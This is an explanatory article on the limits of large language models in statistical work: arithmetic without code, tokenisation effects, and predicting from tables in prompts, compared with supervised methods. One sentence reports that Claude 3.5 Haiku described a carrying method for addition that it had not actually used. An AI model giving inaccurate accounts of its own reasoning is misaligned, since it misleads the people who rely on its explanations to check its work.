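# Using large language models for statistical analysis: where they fail and when supervised methods are preferable

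## Statistical analysis, supervised learning and the places a language model can enter

Statistical analysis uses data to answer questions about the world, such as how common a disease is or which borrowers will fail to repay. Until recently, an analyst chose a method, and a person or program carried out exactly the arithmetic it prescribed. Analysts now also give spreadsheets, survey answers and whole research questions to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. An LLM can produce a total or forecast directly in its reply, sort free text into categories, or write a program that does either. For many of these tasks, the established alternative is a supervised method, which fits a model's parameters to examples with known answers. A fair comparison between the two depends on which part of the analysis the LLM takes over.

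### What an analysis needs

A hypothetical online retailer received 6,000 written complaints last year. Its data file has one row per complaint, with columns for the text, the order value, the number of days the delivery was late, the customer's number of earlier complaints, and whether the customer bought again within six months. The last column is blank if the six months have not yet passed.

The retailer wants to know what share of the complaints concern late delivery. That share is the estimand, the quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. In *What is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart urge researchers to state the estimand precisely, in terms that exist outside any statistical model. "The share of last year's complaints that concern late delivery" meets that standard, unlike "the coefficient on the third variable".

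To estimate what share of 6,000 complaints are about late delivery, an employee reads 400 picked at random and finds 120 that are. The rule "divide the count by the number read" is the estimator, and its result, 30%, is the estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between random samples of 400, and here it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 30% gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 35%.

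The random selection matters as much as the arithmetic. Suppose the retailer also asked every complainant whether the outcome was satisfactory, that 40% replied, and that a quarter of those said yes. The satisfied share of all complainants is then 0.25 × 0.4 + *q* × 0.6, where *q* is the satisfied share among the people who never replied. The file holds no information about *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall share could be anything from 10% to 70%. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, use the same decomposition and prove that if two states of the world would produce identical data but have different answers, no estimator can converge on the right answer in both, whatever the amount of data or computing power. That applies to an LLM as much as to a sample mean. Narrowing the range would require new information, such as follow-up calls to a random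 sample of the customers who didn't reply, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

### Describing, predicting and inferring

*The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics textbook, states, "A dataset does not determine its own estimand." An analyst can use the complaints file for at least three tasks. Description summarises the rows in hand. For example, the average order value across all 6,000 complaints is a calculation with no sampling error. Prediction concerns a new case, such as whether the customer who complained this morning will buy again, and the analyst judges it by how often the predictions come true. Inference uses the rows in hand to draw conclusions about a larger population, such as using 400 complaints to estimate something about all 6,000, and it needs a statement of uncertainty.

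Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, draw the lines a little differently. Their tasks are description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which estimates what would have happened had the world been different. They say all three often require inference from sample to population. They use infant deaths to show why counterfactual prediction is a separate task. To predict the deaths from health records, an algorithm needs only inputs that precede the outcome, and it can find a good mapping without expert help. To estimate the effect of maternal smoking on the deaths, somebody has to decide which other variables to adjust for, because the records alone do not show which to leave out. Birthweight is associated with both smoking and infant death, but smoking itself lowers birthweight, so adjusting for it produces the "birthweight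 paradox", in which smoking appears to protect small babies.

Sosa and Betancourt use the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with an easier one that looks similar. For example, an AI system asked whether a drug lowers the death rate may build a model that predicts deaths and present the drug's coefficient as the answer, although that coefficient may not be the drug's effect. In the retailer's case, someone asks which customers should get a voucher and receives a list of those most likely to leave, although some of them would leave with or without a voucher. These are illustrations, and Sosa and Betancourt do not measure how often the mistake happens.

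### Supervised learning and the held-out test

For 900 of the complaints, the six months have passed, so the retailer already knows whether the customer left. A known answer attached to an example is called a label. It can be a recorded event, as here, or a category that a human coder chose. The analyst randomly splits the 900 rows into 600 for training and 300 for testing. The mlr3 book, a machine-learning textbook, gives this two-to-one split as a common rule of thumb. Too few training rows produce a worse model, and too few test rows produce a noisy estimate of its error.

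Logistic regression is one of the simplest supervised methods. It turns the numbers in a row into a probability *p* of leaving by way of the formula log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × days late + *c* × earlier complaints. The fitting algorithm searches for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the 600 known answers most probable. Suppose it arrives at −1.5, 0.2 and 0.5. For four of the training rows the formula then gives:

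| Days late | Earlier complaints | Label: did the customer leave? | Fitted probability of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | yes | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | yes | 0.57 |

The analyst now applies the formula, unchanged, to the 300 test rows and predicts that a customer will leave if the probability is 0.5 or more. The predictions are wrong for 60 rows, an error rate of 20%. Judging that rate requires a baseline. If 30% of customers leave, predicting that nobody leaves is wrong 30% of the time.

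The 20% error rate can be trusted because the test rows were not used in the fitting. An algorithm can fit its parameters to accidents of the training rows, which makes the error on those rows look too low, but it cannot do this for rows it did not have. The 300 test customers therefore stand in for 300 new ones, and the error rate among them is a sample proportion, like the share of late-delivery complaints, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. This argument does not require the formula to be correct or even intelligible, so it applies equally well to a neural network.

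The test error is a reliable guide only if new customers resemble the old ones, which a change of courier in the autumn could prevent, and if the analyst leaves the test rows alone until the end. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that someone who tries many models on the same test rows and keeps the best will underestimate its true error, sometimes substantially. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error estimates for *k* models chosen independently of *n* test rows are off by at most about √(log *k* / *n*), whereas a simple strategy that exploits earlier test results can bias them by as much as √(*k* / *n*). With 100 models and 10,000 test rows, and ignoring constants, that is about 0.02 against 0.10. Overfitting in practice has been milder than this worst case. On Kaggle, a competition site, contestants check their models repeatedly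 against the same held-out data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### What a large language model does

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. More exactly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into tokens, and it does not necessarily split numbers digit by digit. In English most tokens are roughly words, but in their example a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens.

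In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one, perhaps by a random draw weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the most probable word is "the", at 0.77. An LLM generates every reply this way, whether it is a poem or an average. Asking a question in a prompt works because answers are probable continuations of questions, and further training on instructions and responses makes them more probable.

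The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion, which its developer trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The retailer's logistic regression has three parameters, all estimated from data on the retailer's customers, while none of Llama's were. Sending the complaints file to an LLM as a prompt changes the text the model continues but not its weights. The next-token probabilities are also not a standard error for the retailer's estimand. *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference* (2025) describes LLMs as probability models that remain "oddly disconnected" from hypothesis tests and regression.

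*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out terms for the ways of giving a language model a task. In zero-shot prompting, the user supplies an instruction and no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds some examples with their answers, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, which was as many as fitted in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Current models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a user can paste in a whole training set along with the new cases and read the predictions from the reply, which is called in-context prediction. The model's weights do not change in any of these settings. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it encountered in training.

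Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, usually thousands or more. The fine-tuned model is a supervised method in the same sense as logistic regression, but with far more parameters.

The held-out test also applies to all of these, but while the retailer can keep test rows out of the prompt, nobody outside the developer can keep a public dataset out of the pretraining text. Such overlap is called contamination, and it makes the retailer's private complaints a safer test than a well-known public table. Brown and colleagues looked for contamination in 2020 and found a minimal effect on most of their test datasets and possibly inflated scores on a few.

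### Where a language model can enter

The complaints file shows how many separate openings there are.

- The retailer pastes the order-value column into a prompt and asks for the mean. The model generates the reply token by token, as it would any other text.
- It pastes the 600 labelled rows and one new row, and asks whether the new customer will leave. Here the LLM takes the place of the logistic regression.
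- It pastes the weekly number of complaints and asks for the next four weeks.
- It pastes no data at all, and asks how likely a customer is to leave after a nine-day delay, or what share of shoppers ever complain. Whatever comes back rests on the training text.
- It sends the complaints one at a time with a list of categories ("late delivery", "damaged goods" and so on) and collects the model's labels. The employee who read 400 complaints now has a different role, because those 400 can serve as a check on the machine labels.
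- It puts the machine labels into a regression, to see whether people who complain about damage leave more often than people who complain about lateness. Mistakes in labelling now pass into the regression coefficients.
- It uses a language model only to turn each complaint into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and fits a logistic regression to those numbers together with the days late.
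- It uploads the file, describes the question, and has the model write an analysis script, run it, look at the output and revise. A language model working in such a loop with tools is an agent.

### Computing inside the model and directing computation elsewhere

In conversation, all eight could be described as "using an LLM to analyse the complaints". Rezaee (2026) objects to this loose usage in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, from tables to protein structures. The review sorts results by where the computation that exploits the structure of the data takes place. At levels 1 to 4, the language model does this computation itself as it processes the tokens, and the levels differ only in how much the prompt contains, from a bare task description to worked examples. At levels 5 and 6, which Rezaee calls orchestration, the model writes code or picks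 and calls an outside tool, and the code or tool does the computation. At level 7, a separate network encodes the data before the language model receives anything, and level 8 uses no language model.

Asking an LLM to predict which customers will leave belongs to the lower levels. Asking it to write Python code that fits XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, belongs to level 5, and the trees make the predictions. Good predictions are then evidence that the LLM can set up a good analysis, not that it can replace the trees. Rezaee reports that confusing the levels is the most common overclaim in the papers reviewed. The distinction between levels doesn't depend on that count, which rests on one person's screening. Agreement with an independent rater on which papers to include was only moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

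Some of the retailer's uses combine the two. A language model can turn text into embeddings, and an ordinary algorithm then fits a regression on them. The model can also label data for a regression that is estimated outside it.

In two commercial products, users may barely notice the difference between a number that code computed and one that a language model generated. From August 2025 Microsoft offered testers a COPILOT function in Excel, which sent a prompt and the contents of chosen cells to a language model and put the reply in the sheet. Microsoft's help page, *COPILOT Function*, recommended it for jobs such as classifying feedback, directed users to ordinary formulas such as SUM for numerical calculations, and warned that results could change over time even with the same inputs. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* reported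 that the function never reached general release, and Microsoft set its retirement for 14 September 2026. ChatGPT can instead write and run Python code, which it does "for some data-analysis tasks", according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. The same request for a mean can therefore produce a number that Python computed or one that the model generated as text, and the user has to look for the code to know which.

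"The LLM did the analysis" can mean either, and it often leaves out a further component. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that developers often run a language model inside a controller program, which builds the prompt, tests the candidate answer and determines whether to try again. The success rate of this whole system can be much higher than that of a single reply from the same model. To be usable, a report of a result has to name the model, the tools it could call and any checking program around it.

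The distinction also affects how an analyst can check the work. An analyst can read a script, run it again and, if any random steps have a fixed seed, get the same number. The errors to look for are in the analytical choices, and OpenAI's help page tells users to review code, outputs and assumptions because ChatGPT may pick a method that does not match their intent. Sosa and Betancourt give the example of an automated pipeline that discards records with missing values. If the order value is blank for 1,000 of the complaints, such a script returns the correct mean for the remaining 5,000, and the retailer may never learn that the others were excluded. When the model produces the number itself, there is no comparable procedure to read. Any explanation in the reply is also generated text and need not describe how the model produced the number. The analyst can then only compare the model's answers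 with known ones on rows it has not been given, which is the held-out test again.

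## Arithmetic and summary statistics without code

When the retailer pastes the order-value column into a prompt and asks for the mean, an LLM that does not run code has to produce the digits itself. LLMs often get short sums right and long ones wrong, partly because of how software splits numbers into tokens.

### How software cuts up a number

GPT-3's tokeniser had no special rule for numbers. It gave a token to any string that was common enough in its training text, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. Later developers chose regular schemes. Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM take one digit at a time, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take groups of three, counted from the left. People who put commas in long numbers count from the right. For 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, the two directions give different groups:

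| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When digits are grouped into tokens from the right, each group in the sum covers the same decimal places as the groups above it, so 080 + 456 gives 536. When they are grouped from the left, the sum's groups don't line up with those of the numbers being added, because the sum has one more digit. Adding 830, 352 and a carry gives 1,183, but only 118 fits in the first token, so the 3 moves into the next one.

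Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas, which forces digits to be grouped into tokens from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators such as "#" worked about as well, so the grouping mattered more than the familiarity of commas. In a larger set of problems where the sum was longer than either number, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% right when digits were grouped from the left. Nearly all its wrong answers had three correct digits followed by a wrong fourth, which is the first digit of the next token. GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy when prompted to rewrite the problem with commas before answering.

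Digit grouping still affected arithmetic in 2025 models. *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. Many wrong answers matched the sum that would result from shifting one number sideways. The shift was most often three places in Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to use three-digit groups, and one place in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to use single digits. Splitting numbers into single digits does not solve the problem, since the models that do so made more of these shifts overall.

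### Why the first digit is hard

To add 347 and 589 on paper, a person starts on the right. Since 7 + 9 = 16, they write 6 and carry 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so they write 3 and carry 1 again. Finally, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 936. A language model writes from the left, so it has to produce the 9 before it has written out the columns that supply the carry. If its tokens hold three digits, it has to produce 936 in a single step.

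Sometimes the first digit of a sum depends on the last column. In 347 + 559, the tens column adds up to 9, so it carries only if the units do. They do (7 + 9 = 16), and the sum is 906. In 347 + 552, the units add up to 9, nothing carries, and the sum is 899.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, measure how close such cases are to producing a different carry. Their "carry potential" for a digit adds up the column sums to its right, after dividing the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 589 it is 12/10 + 16/100 = 1.36, and rounding down gives the carry, 1. For 347 + 559 it is 1.06, and for 347 + 552 it is 0.99. They hypothesize that a language model holds a noisy estimate of this quantity and rounds it down, so an error of 0.05 would not change the digit at 1.36 but could at 0.99.

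To test this, they had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add 10,000 sets of three ten-digit numbers and examined its activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. The activations changed smoothly with the carry potential. Mistakes clustered where the potential was close to a whole number and were typically off by one. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. Bie and colleagues found similar errors in much larger models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors came from carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10.

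### How models add small numbers

Researchers have traced the computation in more detail for short sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer at about 92. Another works out from 6 + 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used.

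In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. All three represented a number as a combination of a straight line, which tracks its size, and circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share one position, and adding 9 rotates it to the position for numbers ending in 5. When they replaced a model's activations with values from a formula for this structure, the effect on its answers came close to that of the real activations. The formula explained division and multiplication less well.

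*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark see a definite algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, 226 − 68 activates one neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others that respond to unrelated patterns in the two numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and 158 gets the largest total increase. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Both studies looked at small models and numbers that fit in a single token, and neither found the models using the method taught in school.

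### Why multiplication is harder

Adding two ten-digit numbers takes ten column sums, and the carry is never more than 1. Multiplying them takes a hundred digit products, and the carries are much larger. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) give the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column is 81 + 81 plus 8 carried from the units. That makes 170, so 17 carries to the next column.

Five small open models computed 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four, without writing out any working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5 0.8B. Qwen3.5 2B got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits and 26.5% when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a plausibility check would miss most of them. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7%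 of the time, against 44% by chance. That would fit an internal representation with a component that repeats every two numbers, but the Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern.

Researchers disagree about why language models struggle to multiply. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes this to training. The middle digits of a product depend on many distant digits of the inputs, and standard next-token training does not push a model to learn those links. The University of Chicago's account of the study, *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, reports that a two-layer model that had failed completely reached 99% accuracy once the researchers also trained it to predict the running sums. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the distance comes from writing the problem as a single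 line of text. When the problem is laid out as a two-dimensional grid, a network with 321 parameters can multiply using only neighbouring cells. Since small networks can multiply, the obstacle lies in how language models receive and learn the task.

### A mean, a variance and a count over a long column

Suppose the order-value column holds 48, 112, 35, 75 and 80. The running totals are 48, 160, 195, 270 and 350, and the mean is 350 / 5 = 70. An LLM that answers immediately has to generate "70" without writing any of these totals. A longer column needs more additions, but the network has a fixed number of layers in which to do them before it generates the first digit. Writing out the running totals removes this limit, because each new token brings another pass through the network and the model can read the latest total from the text at the next step.

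Calculating the variance requires the count, the sum and the sum of squares, which here are 5, 350 and 28,098. The sample variance is (28,098 − 350² / 5) / 4 = (28,098 − 24,500) / 4 = 899.5. The subtraction magnifies errors because both numbers are much larger than their difference, so a 1% error in the sum of squares changes the variance by about 8%. Computing the mean first and then squaring each deviation from it is an alternative, but it requires a second pass through the column and carries over any error in the mean.

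A model can miscount the orders above 100 by skipping a row, and the error leaves no visible sign, even though the task needs only a yes or no for each row and a tally. The mean also depends on a count, because its divisor is the number of rows. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Ball and colleagues, in which accuracy at counting and at finding a maximum or median varied with the wording of the prompt and the length and contents of the list. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested a task similar to the retailer's, in which a model has to classify many pieces of text and then count or compare the results. The frontier models of the time struggled at moderate input lengths.

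A written step such as "270 + 80 = 350" takes roughly ten tokens, so a running total over the retailer's 6,000 rows takes about 60,000, and the variance takes several times as many. A line of code that computes either one takes a few dozen.

Length also gives errors more chances to occur. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 6,000 additions:

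| Chance of an error in one addition | Chance that the whole total is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% |

Bie and colleagues found that this formula describes carrying errors within a single long addition fairly well, although several models made fewer mistakes at the last difficult carry than it predicts. How much one slip matters depends on the purpose. An error of 100 in the running total makes the reported total wrong, but it moves the mean of 6,000 orders by less than 2 cents, which may not matter.

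Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer corrects only random errors. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school word problems by changing the names and numbers, and took a majority vote over repeated replies. On one problem, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, still failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%. The failures were concentrated on particular inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and in one of them it gave two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. If the retailer sells a popular item at a price the model tends to multiply incorrectly, the same mistake could recur throughout the column, and the independence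 formula would no longer apply.

### Measured error rates

The most widely quoted figures for everyday calculation come from ORCA, a set of 500 questions on subjects such as finance, health, physics and statistics. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots on them in October 2025 (*The ORCA Benchmark*). Most of the team work for Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators and so has a commercial interest in the result.

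| System | All 500 questions | The 31 on statistics and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 64.5% |

Some of the errors were plain arithmetic mistakes. In a lottery question, ChatGPT-5 gave a figure about ten times too large for the number of ways to choose 6 balls from 76, which is 218,618,940. Other errors reflected strict marking, which counted an answer as correct only if it matched the company's calculator to the last displayed digit. Rounding or precision accounted for 34.7% of all errors, slightly more than miscalculation at 33.4%. One question asked for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy, and the marking accepted only the result of the calculator's rule of thumb (weight divided by age in weeks, times 52). The 45% to 63% range therefore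 understates how often the chatbots were close enough for ordinary purposes. The team also used the companies' own chat interfaces, some of which can run code, so the scores don't strictly measure what a model computes unaided. *AI still can't add up* (2026) reports some meaningful improvement in a rerun on four chatbots early in 2026.

Bie and colleagues tested calculation more directly by asking models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without code execution as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Sideways shifts and borderline carries together accounted for 62.9% of the wrong answers from GPT-5, 87.9% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could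 run code did far better, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

All of those were 2025 models, and newer ones are better. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, has seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers, and gives each model five attempts at each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32. Seven distinct problems is a small sample, and even if the 35 attempts were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. Still, the claim that the best LLMs cannot multiply long numbers is out of date.

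### Strong mathematics and unreliable sums

The same families of models are very good at mathematics. Kim and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro had perfect scores on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school pupils. The Decoder reports in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points more. In their paper on multiplication errors, Bolton and colleagues mention an AI-produced proof for Navier–Stokes.

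These results are compatible because the tasks are difficult in different ways. The hard part of a competition problem is finding the method, and the calculation is usually short. Adding up a column requires no ideas, but the model must complete thousands of steps without a mistake. The test conditions also differ. The FrontierMath scores come from runs at maximum reasoning effort, in which a model can write at length, notice a contradiction and start again. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, and Bolton and colleagues allowed ten tokens. Errors in a proof are also easier to detect, because a checker can usually find the faulty step but can't tell that a total is wrong just by looking at it.

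Bie and colleagues still consider the gap a warning. They argue that a good mathematician can be trusted to add because people learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, but that the same inference doesn't work for an LLM. They also doubt that making models larger will solve the problem alone. The perfect scores of June 2026 are evidence against that doubt for numbers of up to nine digits. The scores are little evidence that a model can handle the retailer's column, since multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 digit multiplications plus the additions, and the column takes 6,000 additions before the model can divide.

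## Predicting from a table placed in the prompt

Instead of fitting a logistic regression, the retailer could paste the 600 complaints with known outcomes into a prompt, add the 300 test rows, and ask an LLM which of those customers left. This in-context prediction needs no training or statistical software. In most tests it is less accurate than an ordinary supervised method, and on tables with many columns it can be no better than guessing.

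### How the procedure works

The retailer first has to turn the table into text. The usual format is CSV, in which each row becomes a line and commas separate the values. Four training rows with two input columns and a label (1 if the customer left) look like this:

```
days_late,earlier_complaints,left
0,0,0
2,1,0
5,1,1
9,0,1
```

The test rows come next in the same format, without the last column, followed by an instruction to return one prediction per test row, in order, as a list of 0s and 1s. A short program extracts the list from the reply, checks its length and compares it with the true answers.

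In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) used this procedure to study Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. They sent the training columns, training labels and test columns as three CSV files in one message. Claude had no tools or system prompt and had to answer in a single reply of at most 16,000 tokens within 60 seconds. The column headings were only numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so Claude could not use any knowledge of what the columns measured.

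The researchers started with 19 small datasets and dropped four that Claude had apparently memorised and four on which no classical method beat guessing. Of the remaining 11, nine were real tables, on subjects such as sonar readings and credit applications, and two were synthetic. They had 150 to 690 rows and 4 to 60 columns. Each prompt contained 80% of a table's rows as training data and asked for predictions on the other 20%. The researchers repeated this over 25 splits and ran eight classical classifiers on the same splits: three versions of nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a random forest, two kinds of boosting and a Gaussian process.

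To compare tables of different difficulty, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that always guessing the most common class scores 0 and the best classical method scores 1. If guessing gets 60% right and the best method 90%, an accuracy of 72% scores 0.4. Claude averaged 0.42 across the 11 tables, with a raw accuracy of 64%.

### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible reasons for this poor result by changing one feature of the data at a time.

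To test whether Claude can handle only classes that barely overlap, the researchers shifted all the rows of one class in a straight line, in five steps, from where the two class averages coincided to where there was a gap between the classes. Every method improved, but Claude's score rose much less steeply than logistic regression's (a slope of 0.089 against 0.368). Even at full separation, Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy, while the classical methods succeeded.

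Another possibility was that Claude had trouble reading columns in CSV text, where the values of one column lie far apart. To check this, the researchers added the correct answer to the table as an extra column. Claude only had to find it among up to 60 others and copy it, and it did so perfectly or almost perfectly for most table widths. So Claude can read a column, at least when the answer depends on only one.

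Rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference, so shortening the numbers won't help, even though software splits long decimals into several tokens. Tokenisation could still be part of the problem, because even a short number reaches the model as tokens.

Finally, Claude might have had too many predictions to make in one reply, so the researchers split each test set into halves and then quarters and sent each part separately. The average score went from 0.422 to 0.412 with halves and 0.407 with quarters, so smaller batches did not help either.

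### Adding columns without adding information

The fifth explanation was the number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested it by changing the width of each table with a random projection, which replaces the original columns with random weighted sums of all of them. Comparing narrow tables with wide ones would not have isolated the effect of width, because the tables also differ in subject and difficulty.

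Suppose a complaint has a delay of 5 days, 1 earlier complaint and an order value of 48. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the first new column is 1.0 + 0.7 + 4.8 = 6.5. With weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, the second is 4.5 + 0.3 + 24 = 28.8. Every row gets the same weights, so rows that were close together tend to stay close together, and a classifier can still tell rows apart. Some detail disappears when there are fewer new columns than old ones.

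They projected each of the 11 tables to 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to its original width. All eight classical methods stayed level or improved as columns were added, because more columns preserved more of the original signal. Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per column, or 0.27 between 2 and 32 columns. From about 16 columns on, it did no better than guessing the most common class on most datasets.

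A second version of the test went in the other direction. The researchers took 20 synthetic two-column tasks, in which the classes form patterns such as spirals and checkerboards, and expanded them to as many as 64 columns. Each new column was a weighted sum of the original two, so the problem stayed the same and no information was lost. The classical methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's accuracy fell rapidly. This is stronger evidence than the first version because only the number of columns changed.

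The effect is less clear-cut than the researchers' word "decisive" suggests. Across the 11 tables, the correlation between width and Claude's score was −0.21, so width accounts for about 4% of the variation between runs. The test with the answer in a column gave −0.17, which the researchers counted as flat. The better evidence is that Claude's score fell more than four times as steeply per column in the projection test as in that one, and that none of the eight classical methods declined.

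The mechanism has not been established, but the amount of arithmetic is one candidate. In the sonar table, comparing each of the 42 test rows with each of the 166 training rows across 60 columns takes 166 × 42 × 60 = 418,320 subtractions. Claude could write out only a tiny fraction of these in 16,000 tokens, so it would have to approximate the rest inside the network. However, predicting a quarter of the test rows at a time requires only a quarter of the subtractions per batch, and these smaller batches did not improve the score.

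Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, also found that complexity matters, but they measured it by "intrinsic dimensionality", which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a table's rows vary, however many columns it has. They tested five smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, on synthetic tables with an intrinsic dimensionality of 4.8 to 32. With no labelled examples, the models did only slightly better than chance, and their advantage shrank as dimensionality rose. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Qwen3-14B scored 0.602 on the simplest tables, 0.561 at a dimensionality of 9 and 0.516 on the most complex tables, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.608, 0.596 and 0.526. The researchers suggest collecting labelled data when intrinsic dimensionality is above about 9. This threshold would not have predicted Claude's failure on the expanded spiral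 and checkerboard tasks, which have 64 columns but an intrinsic dimensionality of 2. The synthetic tables also became harder for a purpose-built tabular model, whereas Garnelo and Czarnecki kept the difficulty for the classical methods about the same.

### What the predictions resemble

The nearest-neighbour method predicts that a new case will have the same label as the most similar training case. For a complaint with 7 days late and 1 earlier complaint, the closest of the four rows above is the one with 5 days late and 1 earlier complaint, at a distance of 2. That customer left, so the method predicts that the new one will leave too. A Gaussian process is a similar but smoother method that uses all the training cases and gives nearby ones more influence. A setting called the length scale controls how quickly the influence fades with distance.

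To find out which method Claude's predictions resembled, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labelled points from each of the 20 two-column tasks and asked it to label a grid of 400 new points. They repeated this ten times with the points in a different order and took the most common label for each grid point. Claude's labels matched those of a Gaussian process with a short length scale on 91.6% of the grid points and those of the nearest-neighbour method on 91.0%. Claude and the Gaussian process disagreed mostly near the boundaries between classes. The open model Qwen3-235B also matched distance-based methods best.

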